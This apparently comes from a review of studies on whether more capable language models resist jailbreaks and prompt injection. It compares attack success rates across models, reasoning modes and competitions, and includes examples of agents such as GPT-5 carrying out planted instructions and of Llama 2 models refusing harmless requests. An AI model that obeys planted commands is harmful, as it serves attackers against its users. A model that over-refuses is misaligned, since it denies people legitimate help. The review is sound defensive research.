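The two Grok results come from the same model and differ only in whether reasoning was on. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, and that of single-message attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%. The 45-point multi-turn drop is far larger than its margin of error, which is about 12 points even if each setting had only 97 independent attacks.

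This is the study's best-controlled comparison, and it suggests that at least one way of making a model more capable also makes it more resistant. A model that reasons before answering may be more likely to notice where a conversation is heading. However, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* found that training models to reason made them worse at following instructions, so a supporter of the byproduct view could argue that Grok resisted better because it was worse at following the attacker's instructions. Cisco did not measure Grok's instruction-following in either mode.

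Reasoning had a similarly large effect on Moonshot's Kimi K2 in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, but much smaller effects elsewhere. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a collection of prompt injections on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust in an earlier public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper suggests that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to look for signs of an attack.

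### Matching attackers against targets

The strongest evidence that capability helps models resist manipulation comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The attackers were 22 open-weight models that the researchers had trained on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The targets included the original versions of those models and several closed ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

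Each attacker pursued 50 prohibited goals, with up to 25 tries per goal, and a separate judge scored every response. The researchers used four kinds of attack and kept the most successful one for each pair of attacker and target. Only one was multi-turn, and they did not run it against the closed models. In two of the other three, the attacker learned from each refusal, but the target received every attempt as a fresh message. The study therefore mostly tests persistence and rewording, and provides little evidence about gradual concessions.

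Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was more capable. For each target, the researchers compared the best attacker's success rate with the target's MMLU-Pro score. After they excluded four early Llama models, a curve based on that score explained 83% of the variation in success rate. The success rate declined gradually as target scores approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then fell rapidly above it.

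The researchers then modelled success as a function of the gap in capability between the two models. Percentages are awkward for this because they can't go below 0 or above 100, so they converted them to logits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. The researchers give this median curve:

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

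If the two models are equally capable, the gap is zero and the logit of success is −0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%.

Now suppose an attacker that scores 62% faces a target that scores 80%. The logits of the two scores are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The logit of success is 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79, or about −2.34, which gives a success rate of 9%.

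Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast that human attackers will become steadily less effective as models improve. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. By the same calculation, such a person would succeed 64% of the time against the target that scores 80%, and 31% of the time against one as capable as themselves.

The absolute rates in these examples are doubtful, because the separate curves that the paper's appendix lists for 27 targets imply much higher ones. For the 23 targets that are not early Llama models, the median constant is +1.23 instead of −0.79, which would mean a 77% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. With those models' median slope of 1.45, the attacker in the second example would succeed 48% of the time instead of 9%. In both versions, success falls as the attacker becomes less capable relative to the target.

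### What the attacker trend says about targets

The slope of each curve comes from many attackers facing one target, so it shows how much an attacker gains from being more capable. To see how much capability protects a target, we can instead hold the attacker fixed and compare targets from the same family. The table does this with the appendix's curves, for a weak attacker that scores 31% on MMLU-Pro and a strong one that scores 62%.

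| Target | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Weak attacker's predicted success | Strong attacker's predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 63% | 52% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59% | 40% | 85% |

The larger Qwen model resisted the weak attacker much better than the smaller one, but the strong attacker succeeded against both nearly every time. The larger Llama model was more vulnerable than the smaller one to both attackers. So the overall trend does not hold reliably within families, where the models are most alike.

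The overall trend also has a serious confounder. Every target that clearly outscored the strongest attacker was a closed model from a leading company such as Google or OpenAI, so attack success falls rapidly just where the targets change from open-weight models to closed ones. The closed models probably had more safety training and may have had filters as well, so either this extra protection or their greater capability might explain the fall.

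The four exceptions, Llama-3-8B and the three Llama 2 models, were far more resistant than their capability would predict, which shows how much protection can matter. Based on its curve, Llama-2-7B would give way to the strong attacker about 12% of the time, compared with 93% for Vicuna-7B. The two models share a base model and have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, but different developers trained them further, so this later training must account for most of the difference.

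Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B was trained to resist attacks, and note that the Llama 2 models sometimes refused harmless requests. Some of the resistance may therefore have made the models less useful. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so Meta's models became both more capable and easier to attack.

### Comparing attack success with instruction-following

The byproduct view is about the ability to follow instructions, and capability is only a proxy for that. Panfilov and colleagues also measured the open-weight models' instruction-following with IFEval, but they did not compare those scores with how easily each target was manipulated. Their published figures allow a rough comparison.

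Across the 22 open-weight models, the rank correlation between a target's IFEval score and the strong attacker's predicted success against it is about 0.12, which is close to zero. If susceptibility to manipulation were a byproduct of the ability to follow instructions, the correlation should be clearly positive, at least on average.

The result differs sharply between model families. Among Meta's ten models, the correlation is about 0.80, so the better instruction-followers were easier to attack. Among Alibaba's seven Qwen models, it is about −0.64. Neither figure is very reliable. Meta's worst instruction-followers were mostly older models with unusually strong refusals, which alone could produce a positive correlation. The Qwen models all had predicted success rates between about 90% and 99%, so small differences determine their ranking.

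These figures also come mainly from single-message attacks, so this comparison would not show whether a model that follows instructions precisely is unusually easy to manipulate over a long conversation.

### Weak correlations in competitions

AISI expected that more capable systems might resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, but found no strong evidence that they do. It compared models' GPQA scores with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success, compared with 83% in Panfilov and colleagues' analysis.

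The attacks came from the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which AISI sponsored and helped judge. The paper and AISI's figure are therefore not independent findings. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs. The attackers could talk to an agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. Hidden instructions worked 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks 5.7%.

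The organisers then collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but its robustness did not improve to match.

The 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues tested newer models, but only against prompt injection. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted command without revealing this to its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, as measured by GPQA (a correlation of −0.31), but with 13 models a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The data are consistent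 with anything from a strong negative correlation (−0.74) to a modest positive one (0.29).

The researchers concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. The differences between companies were much larger than those among the Claude models.

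Some attacks nevertheless worked across many scenarios and models. Versions of one participant's template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Of the 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. None of the collected attacks that had succeeded against one Qwen model worked on Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues see this as further evidence of a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. It gives the byproduct view some support, since all of these models learned to follow instructions. But a simpler explanation for the lopsided pattern is that an attack that beats the most resistant model is likely to be very good, and so should beat weaker defences too, whether or not the models share a basic weakness.

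### Longer tasks and more vulnerable agents

In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between capability and susceptibility to prompt injection. Across 16 of their 19 models, the correlation between MMLU-Pro scores and successful injection was −0.28.

The choice of models in the plot may make capability look more protective than it was. The plot leaves out GPT-5, a highly capable model that failed to resist 26.3% of attacks, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose 3.2% failure rate came from runs that hit a cost limit. Within model families, the larger Llama and Gemma models resisted better than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B failed more often than Qwen2.5-14B.

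The average number of steps a model took to do its ordinary tasks was a better predictor. It had a correlation of about 0.50 with attack success across models, but zero among runs by the same model. An agent that reads more files and runs more commands might have more chances to meet a planted instruction and act on it. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because each model would then also have been more vulnerable in its longer runs.

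Both results can be true at once. Suppose one of the furniture shop's assistants usually takes 20 steps to process an order and obeys planted commands 30% of the time, whether the order is simple or complicated. Another usually takes five steps and obeys planted commands 10% of the time. The assistant that takes more steps is more vulnerable, but giving it simpler orders would not protect it. Something else about the model must explain both the extra steps and the vulnerability, such as a habit of carrying out every task it finds.

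GPT-5 seemed to have that habit. It often treated planted instructions as legitimate preparation for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, the highest rate of any model. This may be these studies' best illustration of the byproduct view, because the same thoroughness seems to have helped both the user and the attacker. However, GPT-5.4 completed nearly as many tasks under attack (87.8%) and followed the planted instructions less than half as often (12.6%), so a model can be thorough without being so easily diverted.

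### Why the studies disagree

The weak correlations are more similar than their presentation suggests. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success, the same as in the 2026 competition and close to the −0.28 in INFUSE. All three suggest that more capable models resist slightly better. The question is why Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger relationship.

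This may be partly because their targets covered a wider range of capability, from half-billion-parameter models to the leading closed ones. A correlation usually weakens when the range narrows. If the spread of scores fell to a third and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.91 (the square root of 0.83) would fall to about 0.59. This could help explain the results of the competitions, which concentrated on leading models. It doesn't explain INFUSE, which included both very weak and very strong models.

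The attackers also differed. Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers that were all less capable than the closed targets. The competitions used people, who could earn money by inventing attacks, share what worked and try again. A capable model may recognize a clumsy manipulation attempt that a weaker model would believe, but have no such advantage against a skilled attacker. This pattern appeared in the two Qwen models, whose difference in capability mattered a great deal against the weak attacker and very little against the strong one.

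Conley and Chang cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues that fits this explanation fairly well. Scores on tests with fixed attacks correlated closely with models' general capability, but scores on tests with attacks that adapt to the model correlated with it much less. A developer that relied on fixed attacks could therefore mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

Whether greater capability helps also depends on the task. To resist a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm, and greater knowledge may help it do so. But a planted command may look like an ordinary part of the job, such as running a script before fixing a file. To recognise it, the model has to keep track of who has the authority to give instructions, and general knowledge helps less with that.

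The same model can therefore do well in one test and badly in another, which a single ranking of models by resistance would hide. When Dziemian and colleagues tried their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro was the second most vulnerable model in Cisco's conversations, at 73%. Amazon's Nova models were among the easier targets for the collected attacks, but Nova 2 Lite was the least vulnerable model in Cisco's study.

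Even the software around the model can affect whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test setup and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models and tasks. Only 22% still worked. Some would probably have failed on any second attempt, but a drop this large suggests that the tools made a difference.

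### When safety training rises with capability

Developers may give their most capable models the most safety training, because those models have the most users and could do the most harm. Capability and resistance would then rise together even if capability did nothing to protect a model. But AISI points out that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up, for example when the attacker writes in a code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring program doesn't.

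Separating the two influences requires models of different sizes with the same safety training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison from the development of Beam, the company's open-weight model. Beam learned its safe behaviour partly from a "teacher", a separate model the company had trained to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In early experiments, the company increased the teacher's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping its training data and method the same.

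The larger teacher wrongly refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests, but the share of harmful requests it handled correctly fell by 3.1%. So the extra size alone did not make the model more resistant. It made the model more willing to answer, which seems to have mostly helped people with legitimate requests. The small loss on harmful requests is what we would expect if susceptibility is a byproduct of the ability to follow instructions, although Reflection AI used a preliminary version of its test and gives no margin of error.

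Later training affected responses to harmful requests more than the increase in size had. While the teacher model learned by trial and error, with rewards for good behaviour, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. After the company combined the teacher model's skills with those of other specialised models, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over conversations of different lengths.
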